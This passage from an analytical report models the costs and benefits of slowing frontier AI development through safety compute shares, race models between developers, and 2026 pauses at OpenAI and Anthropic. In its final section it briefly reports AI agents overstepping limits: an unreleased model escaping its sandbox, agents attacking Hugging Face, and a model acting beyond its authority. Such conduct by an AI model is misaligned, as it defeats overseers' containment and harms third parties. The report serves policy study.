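Gan compares delay with a larger safety share of compute by how much hazard each removes for the same loss of services to customers. Suppose a regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Taking a constant share of compute from customers within that limit would raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

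The table shows the effects of adding one percentage point of safety compute from that position. Services are measured in the model's units. At full speed, customers would receive 31.3 units over the takeoff period.

| Source of the extra percentage point | Fall in cumulative hazard | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if all its chips can later serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
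| Capability research, if none of them can | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking safety compute from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability. But it also delays the end of the takeoff period, which is expensive if the research chips can serve customers afterward. It's better to take the compute from customers in that case, and from capability research if the chips suit only training.

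The answer also depends on the share of compute that goes to capability research, which the table assumes is 50%. Above 64%, taking compute from capability research is cheaper than taking it from customers, even if all the research chips can later serve customers. This is because a percentage point of compute is then a smaller fraction of the research budget, so losing it causes less delay. Below 42%, taking compute from customers is cheaper, even if none of the research chips can serve them later.

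Gan applies this to Anthropic, which devoted at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 to uses other than serving paying customers. Because that share is above 64%, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

The 73% covers more than research, though. Tom's Hardware's lower figure of 66% leaves out free public access but still includes Anthropic's internal use of its models, so the share for capability research alone could be below 64%. Both figures also include some safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026, using labels it described as best-effort.

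The corresponding figure for Anthropic in 2025 was at least 62%, and OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research that year. These shares are too close to 64%, and are changing too quickly, to settle the question.

How customers value the services matters at least as much. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of quantity, so customers who already have a lot of service gain less from a little more. If prices reflect the value of the last unit sold, this implies a price elasticity of demand of two. The short-run estimates mentioned earlier are only just above one, which suggests that the value of extra service falls faster than Gan assumes. Customers' losses would then also grow faster as chips are taken from them, which favours taking chips from capability research instead.

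With a fourth root in place of the square root, the best constant split cuts capability research to 38% of compute, even if all the research chips can later serve customers. With an exponent of three quarters, the developer loses less by taking safety compute from customers than from research, whether or not the research chips can be reused that way. Customers may respond more to prices in the long run, so the case for taking safety compute from research is only suggestive.

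The comparison also leaves out the developer's own profit. Anthropic leaves some customer demand unmet, so Gan infers that it values using a chip for research above the revenue the chip would earn from customers, partly because research helps it stay ahead of rivals. Anthropic could therefore be least willing to use the source of compute that affects customers least.

The timing of safety research can matter more than where its compute comes from. Suppose all the extra compute for safety comes from customers, who lose the same total value of services as before. If the developer gives safety 25.8% of its compute for roughly the first 12 months and then returns to 5%, the probability of catastrophe is 52%, compared with 58% for a constant share. Dividing the period into more stages, each with its own share, lowers the probability to 51%. Early in the period, chips serve fewer customers and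 run weaker models, so customers lose less when the developer uses those chips for safety. The developer also gains the safety knowledge before nearly all of the hazard arises, so the knowledge reduces that hazard.

### Promising a maximum risk or a finishing date

A regulator could set a fixed split of a developer's compute between safety and capability research without knowing how productive safety research is. In most of the cases Gan tests, knowing this in advance would hardly change the best fixed split. The exception is when safety research also speeds up capability research. Extra safety work then causes less delay, so the developer can do more of it.

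But a fixed split of compute leaves the risk uncertain, because the risk depends on how productive safety research is. If capability research keeps 50% of compute and safety research gets 14.5%, the takeoff period ends on the same date regardless of that productivity, but the probability of catastrophe is 58% at baseline productivity, 88% at half the baseline and 97% at a quarter.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed limiting the risk directly, for example to 1% a month for each company. It estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped, which suggests limiting the delay too. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the hazard below a monthly maximum and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months.

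Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge therefore has to reach $\ln 57$, or about 4.05. At the baseline productivity, using every chip for safety research adds 0.236 a month, so reaching that level takes at least

$$\frac{4.05}{0.236} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}.$$

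The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If safety research is less than $17.2/30$, or 57%, as productive as in the baseline, no plan can keep both promises. Even 57% may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no chips for building the final model.

Gan describes one plan that works when productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. The developer puts all of its compute into safety research for a year. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can repeat the full-speed development path with 12.5% of them instead of 50%. The rest stay in safety research. At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether the developer can keep both promises.

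Under the plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. Only 13% of the services' five-year value is lost, because services grow quickly in the model, but few companies could survive the gap. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, 30 months without sales would forgo about $170 billion, more than the $146.6 billion it had available. If safety research is as productive as in the baseline, a version of the plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research loses 4.1% of five-year service value.

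Starting with safety research also works less well if its findings don't carry over to stronger models. If half of the knowledge loses its value as models get stronger, safety research has to be more productive than in the baseline for the plan to achieve both promised results.

In Gan's calculation, a lower full-speed probability of catastrophe doesn't reduce the required productivity, because the ceiling falls in proportion. If the full-speed probability were 25% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the required productivity would fall from 57% to about 35% of the baseline.

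A regulator that drops the deadline can let development take as long as the ceiling requires. But if safety research might achieve almost nothing, the developer might never build the final model within the ceiling. And if a model already in use has a state hazard above the ceiling, stopping development doesn't immediately bring the developer back within it. The developer would have to learn how to make that model safer or take it out of use.

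## How competition raises the cost of slowing down alone

A developer that slows down alone bears the whole cost of its delay, but its rivals share the benefit, because a catastrophe caused by any developer's AI could ruin all of them. The delay also makes rivals more likely to take the lead. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of this problem. In most of them, competition can push developers to go faster than they would if they set their pace together. The models differ on whether developers can hold back without a rule that binds all of them.

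### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of $n$ developers has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. A developer's score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

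A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$. The number $e$, called enmity, is 0 if the developer doesn't mind who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Overtaking is then worth about $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as $s \le \Delta/e$, so $\Delta/e$ is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would lower that probability to 60%.

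Developers can reduce enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models an agreement in which every developer promises to donate part of any extremely large profits. If the winner gives half of its profits to causes that every developer values as highly as its own success, losing is only half as bad. The leader can then adopt twice as much safety. Bova and colleagues find that developers would often gain by joining the agreement, but a winner with enough power might break its promise.

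More competitors make the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1 and no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 50% with two developers and 67% with three. If all capabilities are public, the probabilities rise to 67% and 75%, because a leader can see when a rival is close behind.

### The hurdle for one more month

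In *Racing to the Precipice*, developers choose their safety level once, and the model does not include time. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* extends the takeoff model to several developers and examines when one of them would accept another month of delay. Each developer devotes a constant share of its compute to capability research, and a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake.

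The calculation uses these quantities:

- $V$ is the value of a month, the fall in cumulative hazard when a developer's research takes a month longer, measured as if every developer did the same.
- $N$ is the number of developers.
- $r$ is the monthly discount rate.
- $B$ is what each developer will be worth at the end of the takeoff period if it doesn't win the prize.
- $\Pi$ is the prize for commercial leadership, which goes to one developer.
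- $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of the whole industry's value.
- $\kappa$ is how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant.

Suppose the $N$ developers are tied and one of them delays by a month. Its AI accounts for $1/N$ of the industry's hazard, so the hazard everyone faces falls by $V/N$, and the developer's expected payoff rises by about that proportion.

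Against this, it loses a proportion $r$ because its payoff arrives a month later. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. Its chance starts at $1/N$ and falls by about $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$. Multiplying this by $\Pi$ and dividing by the developer's expected stake, $\Pi/N + B$, gives a proportional loss of $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. The developer accepts the delay if

$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N},$$

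or, after multiplying by $N$,

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Under a common rule, every developer waits the same month. The industry's hazard falls by the full $V$ and no developer's odds change, so the delay is worthwhile if $V \ge r$.

Competition raises the hurdle in two ways. First, a developer that slows down protects its rivals' stakes as well as its own but counts only its own, which turns $r$ into $Nr$. Second, the contest for the prize adds $\kappa(N-1)\pi$, even though speeding up only moves the prize from one developer to another.

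Gan sets $N$ at 3, $r$ at 0.25% a month, $\pi$ at a half and $\kappa$ at 0.075. With these values, a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month, made up of 0.75% for discounting and ignored hazard and 7.5% for the contest. The hurdle is 0.25% under the common rule, so a racing developer requires 33 times as much risk reduction before it accepts a month of delay.

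### A month alone and a month together

The same formulas can express this gap in money. Suppose each of the three developers has a stake of $1 trillion, which is the present value of its expected earnings after allowing for the chance of a catastrophe. The prize is half of the industry's combined $3 trillion, or $1.5 trillion.

| Effect on one developer | It delays alone | All three delay |
|---|---|---|
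| Cost of a later payoff | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Cost of worse odds of winning the prize | $25 billion | None |
| Total cost | $27.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Benefit of the lower hazard, with research at 50% of compute | $27.5 billion | $82.5 billion |

A developer that delays alone sees its chance of winning the $1.5 trillion prize fall from one third to just under 32%, which costs it about $25 billion. Little of this loss would appear in its accounts at the time, because it mostly loses a chance of future leadership rather than current sales.

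Racing developers speed up until they have nothing more to gain from going faster, so a developer that delays alone loses as much as it gains. If all three delay, each loses a small fraction as much and gets three times the benefit. So a developer could refuse to slow down alone and still sincerely want a rule that slows everyone.

At the 10% annual discount rate used earlier for lost profits, with the contest unchanged, a month's delay costs a developer about $33 billion if it delays alone and $8.3 billion if its competitors delay too. Delaying alone is then four times as expensive as delaying together, rather than eleven times.

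### Racing compared with a common rule

Gan works out where developers would settle in each case, and also what would happen if only one of the two competitive pressures disappeared. (The 37 months in the table comes from applying Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period to the research share.)

| Case | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
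| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race but count all the hazard from their own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in this table nearly stops capability research. Takeoff still finishes in under six years because compute keeps growing. The rule is so strict partly because the payoff leaves out sales during takeoff and the benefits society misses while waiting. It shows how slowly the three developers would go if they cared only about what they would be worth at the end, so it isn't a recommendation for a real rule.

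Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done before developers count all the hazard they add, but only 39% if they already do. The difference arises because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. When a developer counts only a third of the hazard from its speed, every private reason to go faster, including the prize, matters three times as much.

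Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, then chooses $\kappa$ to make this each developer's best choice, so the 18 months isn't a prediction. The results are sensitive to $\kappa$. Halving it lowers the research share to 8% and the probability of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling it raises the research share to its maximum of 95%, which leaves no compute for customers, and raises the probability of catastrophe to 81%.

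The $27.5 billion therefore also rests on an inferred reward for arriving early, not a measured one. Gan infers the reward from an assumed speed and an assumed danger, so if developers go fast despite a 75% chance of catastrophe, the reward must be very large. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is only 1.7% a month, and delaying a month alone costs a developer just under $6 billion of a $1 trillion stake. The formula then gives a $\kappa$ of about 0.01, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Below a probability of about 12%, discounting and ignored hazard push research past 50% even without competition.

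Real developers might therefore race because the prize is large or because they think the danger is small, and the model can't show which reason applies. A shared rule would help a great deal in the first case, but developers who think the danger is small would see less reason to agree to one.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one of the three developers commits to a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses.

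| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopt the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, the lone developer achieves 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. If the rivals had kept their research at 50%, near-total restraint by one developer would have lowered the probability from 75% to about 61%, since two thirds of the hazard would remain. The rivals' slowdown accounts for the remaining four percentage points of the reduction.

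The other two developers slow down because the restrained one has almost no chance of winning. Each of the two already has nearly an even chance of the prize, so a further gain in its odds adds proportionally less to its stake. But this response depends on the size of the prize, $\Pi$. If one of three developers shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down when $\Pi$ is more than three times $B$, but speed up and become more dangerous when it is less. In Gan's baseline, $\Pi$ is exactly three times $B$, so a little restraint has no first-order effect on rivals.

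If all three developers promised to adopt the common rule's research share, the promise wouldn't last without enforcement. At that share, another month of delay removes only 0.25% of hazard, far below the 8.3% that a racing developer requires, so each would gain by speeding up again.

Rules that require more safety research but let developers choose their speed also lose some of their effect. If every developer must put 25% of its compute into safety research, racing developers raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, the most the rule allows. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, while a common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4%.

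Gan measures the offset more directly by making safety research 25% more productive. If developers kept the same speed, the probability would fall to 63%. But they respond by raising capability research to 61% of compute, so it falls only to 66%. Across several such cases, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the improvement. Safety research still lowers the risk overall, so the offset is a reason to limit speed as well.

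Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast developers go. In the model, the accord can reduce risk by improving safety work, but each developer still gains as much as before from going faster.

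Gan finds that complete openness could replace a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance the frontier for all of them. Each would then choose on its own the speed that a common rule would set. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

### When developers can respond to each other

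Each developer in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it, so it can't promise to slow down if a rival does, or threaten to speed up if a rival won't. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two developers that can change speed at any moment and see each other's capabilities.

Each developer chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, its maximum. The safety threshold, which is the highest capability that is safe given current safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed $g$, which is less than 1. The hazard of a disaster is zero while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. When that developer is above it, both developers face a hazard that may grow with the distance, and a disaster ends the profits of both.

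Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both developers always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, developers that are tied race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed $g$. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If one falls behind, it races to catch up, while the leader does whatever is best for it, which may mean pausing at once or first racing further above the threshold. Continuing to race doesn't widen the leader's lead, because the follower is already at full speed.

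Suppose a developer's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ from its own progress at full speed and shrinks at rate $\beta$ from its rival's, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. If both pace along the threshold, profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ with no danger. If both race, profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$, but with a hazard $\lambda$. At a discount rate $r$, each unit of current profit is worth

$$\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \quad \text{with pacing and} \quad \frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)} \quad \text{with racing}.$$

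So joint pacing pays at least as well as joint racing if

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

(When the hazard grows with distance, $\lambda$ is the constant rate that would make racing worth the same.)

Both developers prefer pacing, but that doesn't guarantee they will keep to it. In many games, each player would do even better by breaking the arrangement while the other respects it. But here the rival immediately sees the acceleration and races too, so a developer that permanently abandons pacing gets only what it would get if both raced. The same condition therefore makes pacing an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its plan alone.

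A leader might even slow down against a rival that always races. By pacing along the threshold, it gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of profit growth but avoids the hazard while it remains ahead. This is worthwhile if $\lambda$ exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard from racing | Range in the example | What can be an equilibrium |
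|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

In the middle range, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at 0.9 and the discount rate at 3. Two developers that are level get 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down until a rival committed to racing catches up, and then races too, gets about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, because it gives up its lead for a brief period of safety.

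Pacing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, and also when safety progresses faster, because developers then sacrifice less growth by staying at the threshold. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth, and even developers following the pacing profile keep racing. Developers that want to rely on mutual restraint therefore have reason to start before the gap is large.

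### Hidden progress

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not notice for some time that a developer has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag $L$ between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to affect profits and risk. A developer that secretly speeds up from $g$ to 1 can build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if both race from then on.

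Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the example's other numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.6 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, that limit falls to about 0.09. These units don't correspond to months, but the drop shows that much briefer secrecy can undermine restraint when the danger is only moderately high.

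Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a developer's internal research could shorten the lag. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information raises the risk, because developers choose their level of safety once and can use information only to judge how much safety they can get away with cutting. If developers can respond over time, they can also use information to catch a rival that breaks an informal agreement. This second use seems more relevant to developers trying to restrain each other over months or years.

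### Why the models disagree about voluntary restraint

Fudenberg and Koh find that voluntary restraint can last, while Gan finds that it breaks down. Much of the difference comes from how rivals can respond when a developer breaks its promise. In Gan's model, rivals have no chance to react, so a developer keeps everything it gains by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers know that breaking away will start a race.

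The models also differ in where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, every developer adds its own hazard, so two thirds of the danger remains if one of three stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the most capable developer matters, and a leader that paces along the threshold removes the entire hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Restraint therefore improves safety much more in their model, although the leader may lose its position. Their model also has only two developers, and watching and responding to one rival is easier than coordinating with several.

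Real competition has features of both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's. Developers see each other's releases and can react within months, but they see much less of each other's internal work. A less capable developer can still cause a disaster if its safety is poor enough. Voluntary restraint is probably more likely to work among a few closely monitored developers than Gan's calculation suggests. If there are many developers or much is hidden, it is probably less likely to work than Fudenberg and Koh's calculation suggests.

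Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that an opponent's behaviour, a player's position in the race and momentum from the first round all mattered to whether players made unsafe choices. If people respond to unsafe moves with their own, a race may be hard to stop once it has begun. But these findings came from exploratory analyses, and the race was short. Unsafe choices also put only the player who made them at risk, so the experiment didn't test whether people hold back to avoid a disaster that would hit everyone.

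### The number of developers and the price of compute

In Gan's model, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two developers would put 11% of their compute into capability research, with a 53% probability of catastrophe, while four would put in the maximum of 95%, raising the probability to 81%. In these calculations, the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each extra developer instead adds its own hazard, individual developers may race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one developer to five in every case Gan tests.

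*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which a fixed pool of resources is divided among the developers. As the number of developers grows, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, developers keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a developer whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

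Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful than Gan about one developer's restraint. They expect that if a developer can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors will slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals would have little reason to follow a developer that could quietly speed up again.

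Governments might try to slow all developers at once by making compute scarcer or more expensive, but this doesn't always reduce risk. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, giving each developer more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk from AGI depends on whether there are more or fewer developers than the critical number. When there are fewer, extra resources can make the outcome safer because developers spend some of them on safety.

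Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a condition for identical developers. Let $X_s$ and $X_p$ be the compute that a developer spends on safety and on performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

$$X_s^{\,a}\,X_p^{-\theta b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds by $2^{a-\theta b}$. If $\theta$ is greater than $a/b$, this is less than one, so cheaper compute makes developers more dangerous and dearer compute makes them safer.

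For example, if $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and $\theta$ is 2, doubling all compute lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 29%. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by 19%. So the case for expensive compute depends on safety getting much harder as models improve. That may be true, but nobody has measured $\theta$ for frontier models.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that developers slightly behind the leader may cut safety to catch up. It concludes that changing compute prices isn't an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers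 that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

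## What slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic have cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026, and neither has published an estimate of what it lost. Their statements and press reports describe the terms of each slowdown fairly well. The losses are much harder to estimate, and some won't appear in anyone's accounts before 2027.

### The slowdowns and their terms

| Developer | Period | What it held back |
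|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI | From September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, until it has further safeguards |
| OpenAI | From September 2026 | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| Anthropic | February to June 2026 | The general release of its model Mythos |
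| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027, or later | The start of pretraining for its next model |
| Anthropic | Announced in November 2026 | The use of each new frontier model in capability research, for the first 14 days |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The dates come from OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported the September pause, which followed further incidents with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. According to KTVU, OpenAI said it halted GPT-6.1 Astra to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour.

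Anthropic announced Mythos in April but limited access to it, calling it too dangerous for the public. The dates in the table come from an October post on X by Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer. Anthropic is delaying pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if safety and security aren't good enough by January.

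Under the 14-day rule, when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it waits two weeks before using the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety researchers can use the model immediately.

OpenAI's pauses followed misbehaviour by its own agents. If it had carried on, it might have faced another breach, which could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. Comparing the pauses with uninterrupted work therefore overstates their cost. thezvi makes a related point about Anthropic, which he thinks sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that aren't obvious.

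### The pacing essays

Before most of these slowdowns, both companies had endorsed a statement that slowing down alone is hard. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter describes intense pressure on each company "not to unilaterally slow". The signers ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI development everywhere, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

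In September, Amodei (2026) did ask for that in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies and governments in democracies coordinate the pace of progress, and that the US then negotiate with China.

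Only the first of these committed Anthropic to act on its own. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting outsiders watch doesn't slow development, and that every actual slowdown depended on others. Talks between competitors would also need an exemption from US antitrust law. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

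In the second essay, on 30 November, Anthropic delays a training run without waiting for anyone else, which partly answers Infobae's objection. Amodei also outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and limits on the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

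That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's 14 days. In the earlier invented example, it would set the next model back by 20–30 days instead of 4.7. The race models would predict this difference, since a developer can accept a much longer delay when its rivals have the same one. Anthropic's delay may also be shorter simply because it is an experiment, as Amodei calls it.

In an essay published the same day and signed by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches points out that the essay has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Until OpenAI adds some of these, it probably gives up very little by making the commitment.

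### Delayed revenue

Mythos is the best case for studying lost sales, because Anthropic kept a finished model from most customers for about four months. Amodei's second essay doesn't state how much revenue Anthropic has given up.

Anthropic's accounts show no obvious loss of revenue from the delay to Mythos. Revenue grew faster in the second quarter of 2026, when most customers couldn't use Mythos for much of the quarter, than in the third, after the general release. Customers were also waiting for computing capacity, so chips that weren't running Mythos could run other Claude models. Anthropic therefore lost the extra that customers would have paid for Mythos, plus any business that moved permanently to rivals.

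This doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, and the third quarter may have been slower partly because Anthropic didn't use its advantage in the spring. That quarter's price cuts may also have contributed.

The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to estimate because OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts. The cost is at most what the model would have added to OpenAI's earnings. It could be much lower, because businesses might have been slow to adopt an agent that exceeds its authority, and OpenAI might have had to pay for damage the agent caused.

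Anthropic's pretraining delay can't have reduced sales yet. A model that started pretraining in November would have needed months of training and testing before release. Anthropic had also already released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Any lost sales will come in 2027, when the delayed model would otherwise have been on the market.

The prospectus's section on risks warns that safety measures could cost Anthropic revenue and "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"), an article from the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, also reports repeated warnings to investors about balancing safety with commercial interests. But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warnings show that Anthropic's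 lawyers considered such losses possible, but give little indication of how large they might be.

Anthropic may already be losing sales because of a smaller restriction. It is holding some newer models back from general release until it has better misuse classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests). It hasn't published how much demand it is turning away as a result.

### Lost lead

Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. This is the closest thing to a developer's own estimate of a lost lead, but Amodei is chief executive of the company claiming credit for the sacrifice, and he gave no calculation.

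It's also unclear whether Anthropic lost any of its lead. It could keep using Mythos internally, so its research may have stayed just as far ahead of its rivals' as before. In that case, Anthropic missed the chance to sell a better model than anyone else had, and so lost revenue and perhaps customers, but not capability. Adding the lost sales to the full value of the lost lead for Mythos probably counts some of the same money twice.

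The pretraining delay is different because it slows the development of a new model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial in a race" in which the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He says Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If the Chinese developers keep going at full speed, a six-week delay would shorten that lead by 12% to 23%.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, six weeks of progress in late 2026 equals about 12 weeks at the previous year's pace, with a range of 8 to 18.

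The delay holds up only part of Anthropic's work, because smaller research projects and work on existing models continued. When pretraining starts, Anthropic may have more chips and a better training method, so the model could arrive less than six weeks late, or be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November. If Anthropic doesn't extend the delay, six weeks is a reasonable upper limit on how far the schedule slips.

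How much of its lead a developer loses by slowing down depends on its rivals. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch up. If he's right, OpenAI's pauses in August and September may have offset some of the time Anthropic is now giving up, and the two could end 2026 in about the same position relative to each other as if neither had slowed down. As far as anyone knows, neither company planned this. The offset wouldn't help them against Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot, which ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes as still "turning the crank".

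How much the 14-day rule slows Anthropic depends on how long it already spent testing models before researchers could use them. If it spent ten days, the rule would add only four. Anthropic had delayed full internal use of at least one earlier model to test it, so the rule may partly formalise an existing practice.

### Compute and staff moved to safety

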